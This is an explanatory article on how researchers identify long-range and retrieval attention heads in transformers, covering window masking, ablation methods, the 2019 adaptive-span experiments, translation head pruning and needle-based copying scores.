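# Finding long-range retrieval heads in transformers by masking distant context

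## Attention heads, local windows and how a head is tested

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer uses many attention heads in parallel to move information between positions in the text, then processes each position separately. At every position, each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and uses those weights to mix information from them into the current position.

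Several recent models accept more than 100,000 tokens at once, but not every head uses them all. Many heads put nearly all their weight on the latest tokens and the very start of the text, and their output barely changes when everything in between is removed. Other heads retrieve something from far back, such as a name or a number that the model needs. Researchers want to identify these heads, partly to explain how a model finds a fact in a long document and partly to save memory. A model keeps a record of every past token for its heads to use. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, put the size of that record at 137 gigabytes or more for Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, at a length of one million tokens. The model can save memory by not keeping a record of the middle of the text for heads that never need it.

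Attention weights are a poor guide to what a model depends on, although they are an easy way to sort heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review experiments from 2019 in which researchers changed attention patterns drastically without changing the prediction, or removed heavily weighted tokens with little effect. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, explain that later layers may override what a head retrieved, and that a head with thinly spread weights may still carry the signal that matters. Many experiments therefore hide the distant text from a head, or remove the head, and measure the resulting loss in performance.

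### What a head computes

A vector of numbers stands for each token. From it a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with three matrices that training has fixed. The head then compares the query at the current position with the key at that position and at every earlier one. Each comparison gives a score, $s_i = q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

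$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, so modest differences between scores become large ratios between weights. A token that scores 4 gets about 55 times the weight of a token that scores 0. The weights always add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant.

A language model has to predict each token without seeing it, so no position may attend to a later one. The causal mask enforces this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them zero weight because $e^{-\infty} = 0$. Each layer then joins the outputs of its heads end to end, multiplies them by an output projection matrix and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that all the layers read from and add to.

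In older models every head has its own queries, keys and values. Most recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one stored set of keys and values, or KV head. Tan and colleagues write the output of query head $h$, which belongs to group $g(h)$, as

$$O_h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_h K_{g(h)}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) V_{g(h)}$$

This sharing affects what researchers count as a head. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers with 32 query heads and 8 KV heads each, for a total of 1,152 query heads and 288 KV heads. *BOSCH* (Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2026) restricts all the query heads in a group together, because the model can't discard old keys while any head in the group still reads them. So if one query head depends on distant text, all four heads in its group count as long-range.

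Most current models encode position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the attention score between two tokens reflects their distance as well as their content. Different parts of the vectors rotate at different speeds. According to *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026), the slow parts are the ones that still distinguish positions over long distances.

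A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text matches its query. In most trained models, the weight then goes to the first few tokens, whatever they are. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, argue that the opening tokens easily become sinks during training because every later position can read them. They also measured the effect of removing the sinks, using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as unsure as if it had five equally likely tokens to choose from. When Llama-2-13B could read only the latest 1,024 tokens of a 65,000-token book, its perplexity was 5,158.07. When it could read the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line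 breaks gave 5.60, so the content of those tokens hardly matters.

Some newer models let a head give its weight to no token. The MIT HAN Lab, which ran the sink experiments, reported in August 2025 that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models do this by adding one trainable number to each head's softmax.

### Repetition and needles

Two kinds of long-range attention recur in this research. One occurs in induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines by their behaviour on repeated text: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and the model repeats that token. If "Lake Baikal" appears on page 1 and the text on page 40 has just reached "Lake", an induction head attends to the earlier "Baikal". The distance may be very long, but repetition alone is enough to trigger the head.

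A retrieval head attends to the tokens that hold a requested fact. Bayram distinguishes retrieval heads from induction heads because retrieval heads copy the span needed to answer a question, and because researchers identify them by their attention to a known target. A head may belong to both groups.

A needle test gives researchers a known target by hiding a short fact in a long, irrelevant text and asking the model about it. Bayram's needles state a secret passphrase of five random letters and digits, placed 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the way through passages from public-domain books. The passages run from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. An answer counts only if it contains the exact code. The model can't have memorised the code in training because it is random. The researcher chooses its position, so the exact distance to the answer in tokens is known. A passkey test is a needle test in which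 the hidden item is a random string.

### Hiding the distant text from one head

Window masking applies the causal mask's device to old tokens. The researcher picks a number of opening tokens, $T_{\text{sink}}$, and a total number of tokens that the head may still read, $T_{\text{local}}$. For a text of $T$ tokens, Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, define the permitted positions as

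$$\mathcal{I} = \{1, \dots, T_{\text{sink}}\} \cup \{T - T_{\text{local}} + T_{\text{sink}} + 1, \dots, T\}$$

Every score outside this set becomes minus infinity, and the softmax runs as usual:

$$\tilde{s}_i = \begin{cases} s_i & i \in \mathcal{I} \\ -\infty & i \notin \mathcal{I} \end{cases} \qquad o_{\text{local}} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}} e^{s_j}}\, v_i$$

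The masked head still uses its own queries, keys and values. Masking only shrinks the sum in the softmax denominator, so the weight on each permitted token grows in proportion to what it was before.

A line of algebra shows when this does anything. Let $m$ be the share of weight that the unrestricted head puts inside the local window, and let $o_{\text{distant}}$ be the output it would give if it could read only the hidden tokens. Then $o = m\,o_{\text{local}} + (1-m)\,o_{\text{distant}}$, and the change that the mask causes is

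$$o_{\text{local}} - o = (1-m)\,(o_{\text{local}} - o_{\text{distant}})$$

Both factors have to be large. A head may put 80% of its weight on distant tokens and lose nothing when they are masked, if their values average out to much the same as the values nearby. One of Xiao and colleagues' objections in *DuoAttention* to sorting heads by attention alone is that it ignores the values. They instead classify a head by how much the model's output changes when that head can read only sinks and recent tokens. If the output changes substantially, they call the head a retrieval head, a broader use of the term than Bayram's. "Long-range head" fits better, since the test doesn't show that the head retrieved any particular fact.

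The share of a model's heads that count as long-range depends on the size of the local window, which varies between studies. Donhauser and colleagues allow 128 tokens in total, including 16 sinks. The DuoAttention experiments identify heads using 128 sink tokens and 256 recent ones. Ghaddar and colleagues use a window of 1,024 tokens. A head that regularly reads something 500 tokens back would count as long-range in the first two studies and local in the third, even if all three agreed on what the head does.

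The mask also leaves open an indirect route to distant information. The vectors of recent tokens already contain whatever earlier layers mixed into them, so a fact can travel in short hops from layer to layer and reach a head that reads only nearby tokens. With 112 recent tokens per layer, 32 layers could in principle carry a fact across about 3,500 tokens. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) measured such relays in transformers that process video. It compared the more local half of the heads with the more global half by disturbing one spot and recording the response at distant ones. The global half gave the stronger response in early layers, but the local half gradually overtook it deeper in the network. The balance may be different in language models. Because such relays are possible, masking one head tests only whether its own direct reading of distant tokens matters.

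### Taking the head out altogether

A knockout removes a head's whole output, including information from both nearby and distant tokens. In zero ablation, researchers replace that output with zeros just before the output projection. This is the easiest kind of knockout to program, though perhaps the hardest to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning inside a network, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zero ablation usually gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

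Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference texts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes this as deleting the information that varies across those texts, so information common to all of them remains. If every reference text is an English needle test, the average still carries the information that the text is English and a needle test, and loses only the particular code. The choice of reference texts therefore affects what the experiment tests.

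Patched knockout replaces the head's output with its output from another real prompt. Suppose the needle gives the number 48213. Tan and colleagues make a copy of the prompt with a different number of the same length, run the model on both, and transplant one head's output from the altered run into the original. Because the prompts are otherwise identical, the transplant changes little besides the information the head carried about the number. They then subtract the altered answer's logit, the model's raw score for a token before conversion to a probability, from the right answer's logit. The head's score is the drop in this difference after the transplant, as a fraction of the full gap between the two runs. If the difference is 6 on the original prompt and -4 on the altered one, and the transplant lowers it from 6 to 4, the score is 2/10, or 0.2. They also freeze the outputs of later attention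 layers so that other heads can't make up for the loss.

*The Hydra Effect* distinguishes mean ablation from resample ablation. Mean ablation replaces a head's output with a single average output, which the head may never have produced. Resample ablation is the general name for replacing the output with ones the head produced on other inputs. These real outputs are inserted one at a time, and the resulting damage is averaged.

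All of these test whether a head matters to the model, while window masking tests whether the head's access to distant tokens matters. If the model relies on a head that always reads the previous word, every kind of knockout might do damage, but a window mask would not affect the head. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) used an intermediate test. It blocked only the characteristic induction pattern in a set of heads and left the rest of their attention in place. Performance fell about as much as it did with the heads removed completely. For those heads, at least, most of the contribution to performance came from reading the matching tokens.

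### A worked example

In this example, a head attends to seven tokens: a sink at the start, a distant target, three distant fillers and two recent tokens. To keep the arithmetic short, each value is a single number instead of a vector.

| Token | Score | Value | Weight, all tokens | Weight, sink and recent | Weight, recent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 2 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.576 | 0 |
| Distant target | 4 | 1 | 0.775 | 0 | 0 |
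| Three distant fillers (each) | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0 | 0 |
| Two recent tokens (each) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.039 | 0.212 | 0.5 |
| **Output** | | | **0.79** | **0.08** | **0.20** |

When all tokens are visible, the head's output is 0.79, nearly all of it from the target. Window masking lowers the output to 0.08 because it hides the target, and most of the target's weight moves to the sink, which has a value of 0. If the mask hides the sink too, the two recent tokens share all the weight and the output is 0.20. This is closer to 0.79, but only because the recent tokens now get all the weight instead of the 8% they had before masking.

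If the target instead scores 0 and each recent token scores 3, with everything else unchanged, the unrestricted output is 0.175. Keeping only the sink and the recent tokens visible gives 0.169, a change of 0.006, so the head counts as a streaming head. Hiding the sink as well gives 0.20 again, a change of 0.025, which makes this local head look about four times as dependent on hidden tokens as it is. Zero ablation changes the output far more, from 0.175 to 0, but that change has almost nothing to do with distance.

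### What to measure

Two widely used scores need no intervention. Attention mass is the total weight that a head puts on the target. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, average it over the question's tokens, then subtract the mass that the same head gives to the same needle when the question is uninformative. Without the subtraction, a head that puts high weight on a certain part of the text, or on digits wherever they appear, would score well whatever the question was. Mass can also measure locality. Donhauser and colleagues call a head local at a given token when enough of its weight, such as 60%, falls inside the local window. In the worked example, that share is 18% for the head that reads the target and 92% after the change of scores.

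Copying frequency depends only on the token a head attends to most. The usual retrieval score is the share of answer tokens for which this is the matching token in the hidden fact. Bayram uses a simpler version, which checks only whether the most-attended token at the answer position is anywhere in the hidden fact, and labels a head a retrieval head when its average score exceeds 0.1. Both versions ignore how much weight the top token gets, so a head with 30% of its weight on the right token and 25% on a wrong one scores the same as a head with 99% on the right one. A head that reads the relevant sentence without copying from it may also get no credit.

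The other scores compare the model before and after an intervention. Change in loss measures how much worse the model predicts the actual next token. Researchers often give it in nats, and a rise of 1 nat means the correct token's probability typically fell by a factor of about 2.7. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) zeroed each of the 16 heads of a small transformer at three phases of learning. Before a transition in learning, zeroing any one head raised the loss by less than 0.02 nats. In the middle of the transition, zeroing one head raised the loss by 1.41 nats in one setting, which cuts the correct token's typical probability to about a quarter. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of score at a larger scale, with mean ablation and 10,000 web documents.

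A related score, which doesn't require a correct answer, compares all of the model's next-token probabilities before and after. The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Single heads tend to score very low. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) found a maximum of 0.005 across 60 heads, about 1/24 of the effect of removing the non-attention block in the same layer.

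On ordinary text, the numbers are also low because most tokens are predictable from the words just before them. Xiao and colleagues gave this as their reason for building the DuoAttention test on planted passkeys. Suppose one token in 500 needs distant text, and masking a head raises the loss by 4 nats on that token and leaves the others unchanged. The average loss rises by only 0.008 nats, so someone ranking heads by average loss could easily miss the most important long-range head in the model.

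DuoAttention scores the change in the hidden state, the vector that the last layer produces before the model turns it into word probabilities. The score is the squared difference between that vector with full attention and with restricted attention, computed only at the passkey tokens. It detects shifts too small to alter any word, but a large score can also come from shifts that would never alter one, so it still needs to be checked against the model's behaviour.

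Task accuracy is the most direct score but also the coarsest. Ghaddar and colleagues count a needle example as correct only if the model predicts every token of the answer, and average over examples. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) uses 100 passkey samples per setting in texts of 32,000 tokens, so its accuracy moves in steps of one percentage point. Masking one head may greatly lower the probability the model gives the answer without changing whether it gets any sample right, and accuracy would then stay the same. Accuracy works far better for testing groups of heads.

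### The procedure

The researcher first chooses a text containing information that the model can get only from far back, since otherwise no mask will reveal anything. The researcher then sets the window size and the number of sink tokens, which determine what counts as "distant". The model is run once without a mask, and then again with the mask on one head, or on one KV head with its whole group, and everything else unchanged. The head's result is the difference between the two runs on the chosen score. The researcher then removes the mask and repeats the test on the next head.

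According to Kadem and Zheng, testing heads individually takes one evaluation for each head in each layer, or 144 for BERT, a Google model from 2018. Testing the 1,152 query heads of Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts takes 115,200 runs over long text. This is a good reason to use shortcuts such as DuoAttention's learned gates, which score all heads in one training run.

The result is a ranking of heads with no natural cutoff. Wang and colleagues call the top 5% of heads retrieval heads, but they chose that percentage, so it isn't an estimate of how many such heads exist. A threshold like Bayram's lets the number vary from model to model, but the number still depends on the threshold chosen.

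Heimersheim and Nanda would call the work described so far exploratory. One-at-a-time tests suggest which heads matter, and a confirmatory test then has to intervene on many heads at once and check that behaviour changes as predicted. Testing heads together matters because, if two heads do the same work, removing either may have no effect while removing both does serious damage. Ghaddar and colleagues add that a head's local or global behaviour can change once other heads are restricted to local windows. When they searched for the best set of heads to restrict, many heads in the set at a target of 50% were no longer in it at higher targets.

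Wang and colleagues confirm their ranking properly, by ranking heads on one set of examples and testing on another. As a control, they remove random heads from outside the top group, taking as many from each layer as the top group has there, and repeat the draw three times. They match layers because removing heads from some layers may do more damage than removing them from others, whatever the heads' function. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that also takes in sound and video, accuracy at recalling a spoken number was 98.3% before any removal, 96.9% after removing the random heads and 0% after removing the retrieval heads. Bayram found the same contrast in text, where removing 87 detected heads cut accuracy on needle tests from 1.00 to 0.00 and removing 87 random ones didn't change it. When the ranking is meant to find heads that can do without distant text, the control is to restrict heads in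 a random order. *Autonomy-of-Heads* includes this control.

Removing random heads is an incomplete control because it matches the number of heads removed but not the size of the disturbance. A head with a large output shifts the residual stream more than a head with a small one, regardless of what information it carries. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, built a stricter control for image models. They took the disturbance that mean ablation causes in a block of the network, shuffled its components to keep its size but remove its meaning, and applied that instead. In DeiT-Small, an attention-only model, real ablations of a block reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than shuffled ones. In the smallest MambaVision model, which mixes attention with another kind of layer, the two reduced accuracy by almost the same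 amount, so most of the apparent loss of a block's contribution was the effect of a disturbance of that size at that place. The same control could be applied to single heads in language models without much difficulty.

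## The 2019 experiment in which each head learned its own span

The procedure above starts from a finished model, but in an earlier experiment each head learned its own distance limit during training. Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, built language models this way at Facebook AI Research. Each head's limit cuts off more distant tokens completely. Sperber, Niehues and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Attentional Acoustic Models*, had already trained a separate width for each head of a speech recogniser, but that width only lowered the scores of distant sounds gradually.

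Sukhbaatar and colleagues let each head learn its own span, the number of past tokens it can read, to save computation. In a standard transformer, all heads shared one span, and a longer span required more computation. In one such model, they found a head that gained nothing from a long span because it put most of its weight on the last few tokens, and another that spread its weight evenly over all the available tokens.

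### A mask with a sloping edge

A span is a whole number of tokens, and gradient descent, which trains a network by many tiny adjustments, can't adjust a whole number. Facebook AI's *Making Transformer networks simpler and more efficient* (2019) gives this as the reason for using a soft mask, which fades out instead of stopping dead:

$$m_z(x) = \min\left[\max\left[\frac{R + z - x}{R},\, 0\right],\, 1\right]$$

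Here $x$ is the distance back to a token, $z$ is the head's learnable span, and $R$ is the length of the ramp, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues set to 32. The mask equals 1 up to distance $z$, falls linearly to 0 over the next 32 tokens, and stays at 0 beyond that. If $z$ is 100, a token 90 steps back is fully visible, one 116 steps back has a mask value of 0.5, and one 132 steps back is fully masked.

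The mask then enters the softmax. With $s_{tr}$ for the score between positions $t$ and $r$, and $S$ for the longest span that any head may have, the weights are

$$a_{tr} = \frac{m_z(t-r)\, e^{s_{tr}}}{\sum_{q=t-S}^{t-1} m_z(t-q)\, e^{s_{tq}}}$$

The mask also appears in the denominator, so the weights still add up to 1. Multiplying by $m$ has the same effect as adding $\ln m$ to the score, so $m = 0$ hides a token just as window masking does. Unlike most later masks, this one also applies to the opening tokens.

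Nothing so far discourages long spans, so the training loss includes a charge for them:

$$L = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_T) + \frac{\lambda}{M} \sum_i z_i$$

$M$ is the number of heads in a layer, here 8, and $\lambda$ was normally 0.000002. Another 1,000 tokens of span for one head therefore added 0.00025 to the loss, and training lengthened the span only if better predictions reduced the loss by more than that. So a learned span shows whether distant text improved predictions enough to outweigh a penalty that the researchers chose. When they raised the maximum span to 8,192, the spans didn't grow past 4,000 until they cut $\lambda$ to a quarter of its normal value.

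The starting span may also matter. Every span began at 0, and the mask has a slope only on its ramp, so the prediction loss can lengthen a span only through tokens at most 32 steps beyond the current limit. A head that would benefit from a name 3,000 steps back gets no signal from that name until its span has grown nearly that far. *Not All Memories are Created Equal* (Sukhbaatar, Ju and colleagues, 2021) describes the same property in a later method, which reuses the mask but gives each stored token a lifetime instead of giving each head a span. In speech recognition, one of Sperber and colleagues' models got 16.96% of words wrong when its heads started narrow and 15.89% when they started wide. Sukhbaatar and colleagues report no run with long starting spans in the 2019 experiment, so some of their short spans could result from starting at 0.

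### Five long heads out of 96

The models learned to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time, on two datasets of 100 million characters each. text8 contains only lower-case letters and spaces, while enwik8 keeps the punctuation and markup. In text8, 1,000 characters is about 170 words, and the maximum span of 8,192 characters is about 1,400 words.

The score is bits per character, and lower is better. A score of 1 bit corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely characters. The table compares the adaptive models with T12 and T64, which use a fixed context of 512 characters, and with Transformer-XL, which stores its vectors from earlier stretches of text so that heads can still attend to them.

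| Model | Layers | Average span (text8) | text8, bits per character | enwik8, bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T12 | 12 | 512 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Adaptive span, small | 12 | 314 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| T64 | 64 | 512 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Transformer-XL | 24 | 3,800 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive span, large | 24 | 245 | 1.07 | 0.98 |

The large adaptive model slightly beat Transformer-XL with an average span about a fifteenth as long. The models also differ in other ways, including size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of learning the spans. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also trained fixed-span versions of their own small model, which is a fairer comparison. Both versions improved as the maximum span rose, but the adaptive models improved more and needed up to 70% fewer arithmetic operations. The comparison doesn't include a maximum span of 8,192 because a fixed-span model with that span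 didn't fit in memory.

Spans varied far more between heads than the average suggests. In a 12-layer model with 96 heads and a maximum span of 4,096 characters, all 40 heads in the lowest five layers stayed at the minimum, where a head can attend only to the 32-character ramp, or about five words. Facebook AI counted five heads with a span over 1,000. A few heads in the higher layers had spans of several thousand characters, though span didn't increase steadily from layer to layer.

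Five of 96 heads is about 5%, but this figure can't be compared directly with later estimates of the share of long-range heads because the units differ. A head that reads 170 words back would fit within the 256 recent tokens that the DuoAttention experiments leave visible, so it could count as a streaming head there.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried a span that each head recalculates at every character from its current input. With a maximum span of 1,024 characters, this version matched the ordinary adaptive one at 1.08 bits per character on text8's development set, but its average span was longer, at 149 characters compared with 123. The span lengthened where the next character is harder to guess, at the beginnings of words and inside compounds, such as just before the "l" of "overlook".

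The finding about lower layers has good independent support. In *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?*, Rae and Razavi (2020) set the ranges by hand in a 24-layer Transformer-XL. Some layers could read a memory of thousands of characters, and the rest only 128. On enwik8, long memory in all 24 layers gave 0.9846 bits per character, and long memory in four evenly spaced layers gave 0.9916. Placement mattered a great deal, since long memory in the 12 lowest layers worked worse than in the top layer alone.

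Rae and Razavi suggest that a model has to assemble characters into a name before it can usefully search for that name thousands of steps back. That can't be the whole reason, because they saw the same pattern in a word-level model. With long memory in only three of 18 layers, perplexity was 18.4 when the three were evenly spaced and 20.1 when they were the lowest, against 18.3 for the full model. They ran each setting only once. Still, their design has no penalty on span length and no span that starts at 0, so neither can explain why long-range memory helped so little in the lower layers.

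### Models adapt to the limit

In both experiments, unlike in window masking, the model trains with the limit in place. All its other weights can adjust, and another head can learn to do what a restricted head would have done. A short learned span therefore doesn't show that a head in an ordinary model is local. Later work tests models that are already trained. Xiao and colleagues, for example, learn their gates while keeping the model's own weights frozen.

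Fine-tuning a model with a restricted attention window in place can restore most of the accuracy lost when the window is first imposed. In *SWAA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) restricted every second layer of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to a window of about 2,000 tokens. On questions about chat histories averaging 24,000 tokens, accuracy for the version that reasons before answering fell from 73.0% to 13.4%. Light fine-tuning with the window in place brought it back to 63.6%. The training data don't explain the recovery, since the same fine-tuning raised the unrestricted model only to 74.6%. Lost attention sinks explain only part of the original fall, since keeping the first ten tokens visible, without any fine-tuning, brought accuracy to just 25.8%.

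Fine-tuning raised accuracy only to 18.8% when the window covered every layer, so the weights could adapt only if some layers still read the whole text. The choice of layers also mattered, at least for exact retrieval. Yu and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models, one with full attention in the odd-numbered layers and the other with full attention in the even-numbered layers. Both could read the full text while writing their answers. The odd-layer model scored 73.2% on the chat questions and 74.0% on a difficult needle test, while the even-layer model scored 66.0% and 8.0%. These restrictions apply to whole layers, so the results don't carry over directly to single heads.

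Training with a limit from the start seems to leave much more freedom in choosing which heads read which parts of the distant context. In *CoWindow Attention* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026), every KV head reads the opening and most recent tokens, and a fixed rule divides the distances in between into equal slices, one for each KV head. Models of up to 14 billion parameters closely matched full attention in perplexity. In a controlled test at a length of 8K tokens, accuracy was 89.73%, against 89.97% with full attention, and it was much lower when the heads' distant slices duplicated one another. Some head has to read each part of the past, but a rule can choose which one without considering what the heads do.

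Zhao (2026), in *Asymmetric Attention Heads*, similarly found that fixed or random assignments of windows of 512 to 4,096 tokens could compete with assignments based on the heads' behaviour. Zhao's runs were small and used one random seed, so this is weak evidence on its own. Together with the results from the larger CoWindow models, it suggests that the five long heads of 2019 were one of many workable ways to divide long and short spans among heads.

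### Removing whole heads from translation models

Two other studies from 2019 examined how many heads a model needs. Both dealt mainly with translation, where an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. They measured quality in BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) multiplied each head's output by a learnable gate and added a penalty for the expected number of open gates. This resembles the penalty on spans, except that it is the same for each open head, however far the head reads. They started with a trained model and kept training the encoder as the gates closed. On English–Russian news text, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.15. On film subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered it by 0.25.

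Many of the last heads to be pruned had recognisable functions. Some tracked grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its subject. Others put their largest weight on the word immediately before or after the current one at least 90% of the time. When few heads remained, some that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set heads to zero in trained models without retraining them, which makes their study the closer precedent for later knockout tests. Removing one encoder head at a time from an English–French model changed BLEU significantly for only 8 of 96 heads, and removing four of those raised the score. Most layers still worked with a single head. The main exception was the last encoder–decoder attention layer, where keeping only the best head lowered BLEU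 by at least 13.5 points.

Removing many heads at once did much more damage than removing one. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of all the heads in the translation model, and 40% in BERT, before performance dropped sharply. With about a fifth of the encoder heads left, their translation model scored around 30 BLEU, down from 36, while Voita and colleagues' retrained model had lost almost nothing. Retraining seems to account for much of this gap, though the comparison is rough because the languages and model sizes differ.

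Neither study separates reading distant tokens from reading nearby ones, and the texts were too short to test the difference. The sentences in Voita and colleagues' data averaged 24 tokens for news and 8 for subtitles. Limiting a head to a 128-token window would hide nothing in a typical sentence, so the test would classify every head as a streaming head.

*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) did isolate the effect of attention to nearby words, though by training new models. It replaced the attention weights of every head that attends within a sentence with a fixed bell curve. The curve puts 40% of the weight on the current word or an adjacent one, 24% on each word beside that, and almost nothing more than two words away. English–German translation scored 26.3 BLEU, against 26.8 for the normal model. For English–Romanian the scores were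 32.9 and 33.0, and removing these heads altogether gave 27.0. Attention to neighbouring words clearly helped, but attention further away in the sentence added little. Also fixing the decoder's attention to the encoder by position lowered the English–German score to 21.7, because the decoder has to find the source words it is translating and their position alone is a poor guide.

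## Retrieval heads found by counting copied tokens

The translation experiments of 2019 couldn't show which heads read distant text, because the sentences were too short. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for such heads using needles hidden in texts of up to 50,000 tokens, and called them retrieval heads. They selected heads by what each one attended to while the model recited the needle, then disabled those heads to see what the model could no longer do. They didn't restrict any head to a local window, so the experiments don't show how much those heads depend on distant text.

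### A score for copying

One needle is a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park, on a sunny day, as San Francisco's best activity. The model has to repeat this when asked. At each step of the answer, a head copies a token if its largest attention weight falls on a token inside the needle and the model writes that same token. If $k$ is the needle and $g_h$ is the part of it that head $h$ copies, the head's score on the test is

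$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", with one token per word. When the model writes "sandwich", a head gets credit if its largest attention weight is on that word in the needle. If its largest weight is on the start of the text when the model writes "Dolores", it gets no credit for that token. A head that copies nine of the ten tokens scores 0.9.

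An induction head could in principle score 0.9 here without using the question. Once the model has written "eat", the head can find "eat" in the needle, attend to the word after it, and repeat this for each later word. Only the first word requires more than this matching. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that induction heads and retrieval heads are closely related. They distinguish their work by its larger models and its focus on factual recall, but the score doesn't separate the two kinds of head.

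For the detection run, the researchers used three needles, each with its own question and surrounding text. They tested each needle at 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and at ten depths, which makes 600 tests per model. They also checked by hand that the model couldn't answer from memory. A head's final score is its average over the tests, and a head that scores above 0.1 counts as a retrieval head. Increasing the number of needles from 10 to 100 didn't change the results for Mistral 7B, a small open model.

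A head can average 0.1 by copying a tenth of the needle in every test or the whole needle in a tenth of the tests. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. In Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama-2-7B with further training on long texts, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test. In Yi-6B-200K, another long-context model, 36 did. Other heads copied only in some contexts, or copied only certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park". *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that retrieval heads also change from one generated token to the next.

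### How many heads pass

Wu and colleagues tested models from four families, mostly with 6 to 34 billion parameters. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly zero. Only 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, and 0.1% to 0.8% scored above 0.5.

The documentation for their code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* (2024), lists the ten highest scores in Llama-2-7B-80K. Head 19 in layer 16 comes first with 0.94, followed by head 15 in layer 11 with 0.92. The sixth score is 0.56 and the tenth is 0.40. Six of the model's 1,024 heads (0.6%) score above 0.5. A figure caption in the conference paper gives 3.2% for this group, but that seems to be the share above 0.1, or about 33 heads.

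In five models measured by Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), the number of retrieval heads was far more stable than their share of all heads. *DeCoRe* applied the same score as Wu and colleagues and found that it dropped below 0.1 just before the 50th-ranked head in every model. That is between 4% and 5% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, but less than 1% of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3-70B. This later result casts doubt on Wu and colleagues' claim that the share stays near 5% whatever the model's size.

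Mostly the same heads did the copying after further training. The scores of Llama-2-7B and its 80K version had a correlation of 0.84, although the original model's context window was only 4,000 tokens. So the heads that retrieve over long distances already exist before long-context training. The correlation was 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model probably built from a Mistral model.

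The correlations between families were all below 0.1. This is weak evidence that the families organise retrieval differently, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Even if two models each contain a head with the same function, there is no particular reason for it to be head 19 in both.

### Removing the heads

Wu and colleagues used new needles to test the effect of masking heads. Llama-2-7B-80K scored 63.6 on the needle test with its top 20 retrieval heads masked, compared with 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. They repeated the test on Yi-6B-200K and Mixtral, and all three models scored below 50 once about 50 retrieval heads were masked. In Llama-2-7B-80K, about 17 of those 50 heads hadn't passed the threshold.

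The code masks a head through either its attention matrix or its query. If masking the query means setting it to zero, every token gets the same attention score, and the head outputs the plain average of all the values. The head can then no longer select tokens, but it still produces an output.

When Wu and colleagues masked the heads scoring above 0.4, roughly the top ten in Llama-2-7B-80K, the model typically began to give incomplete answers, such as mentioning the sandwich but leaving out Dolores Park. As they masked more heads, it increasingly invented answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Their explanation for this gradual decline is that each of the weaker heads recovers only part of the needle, which fits the finding that many heads copy only certain phrases.

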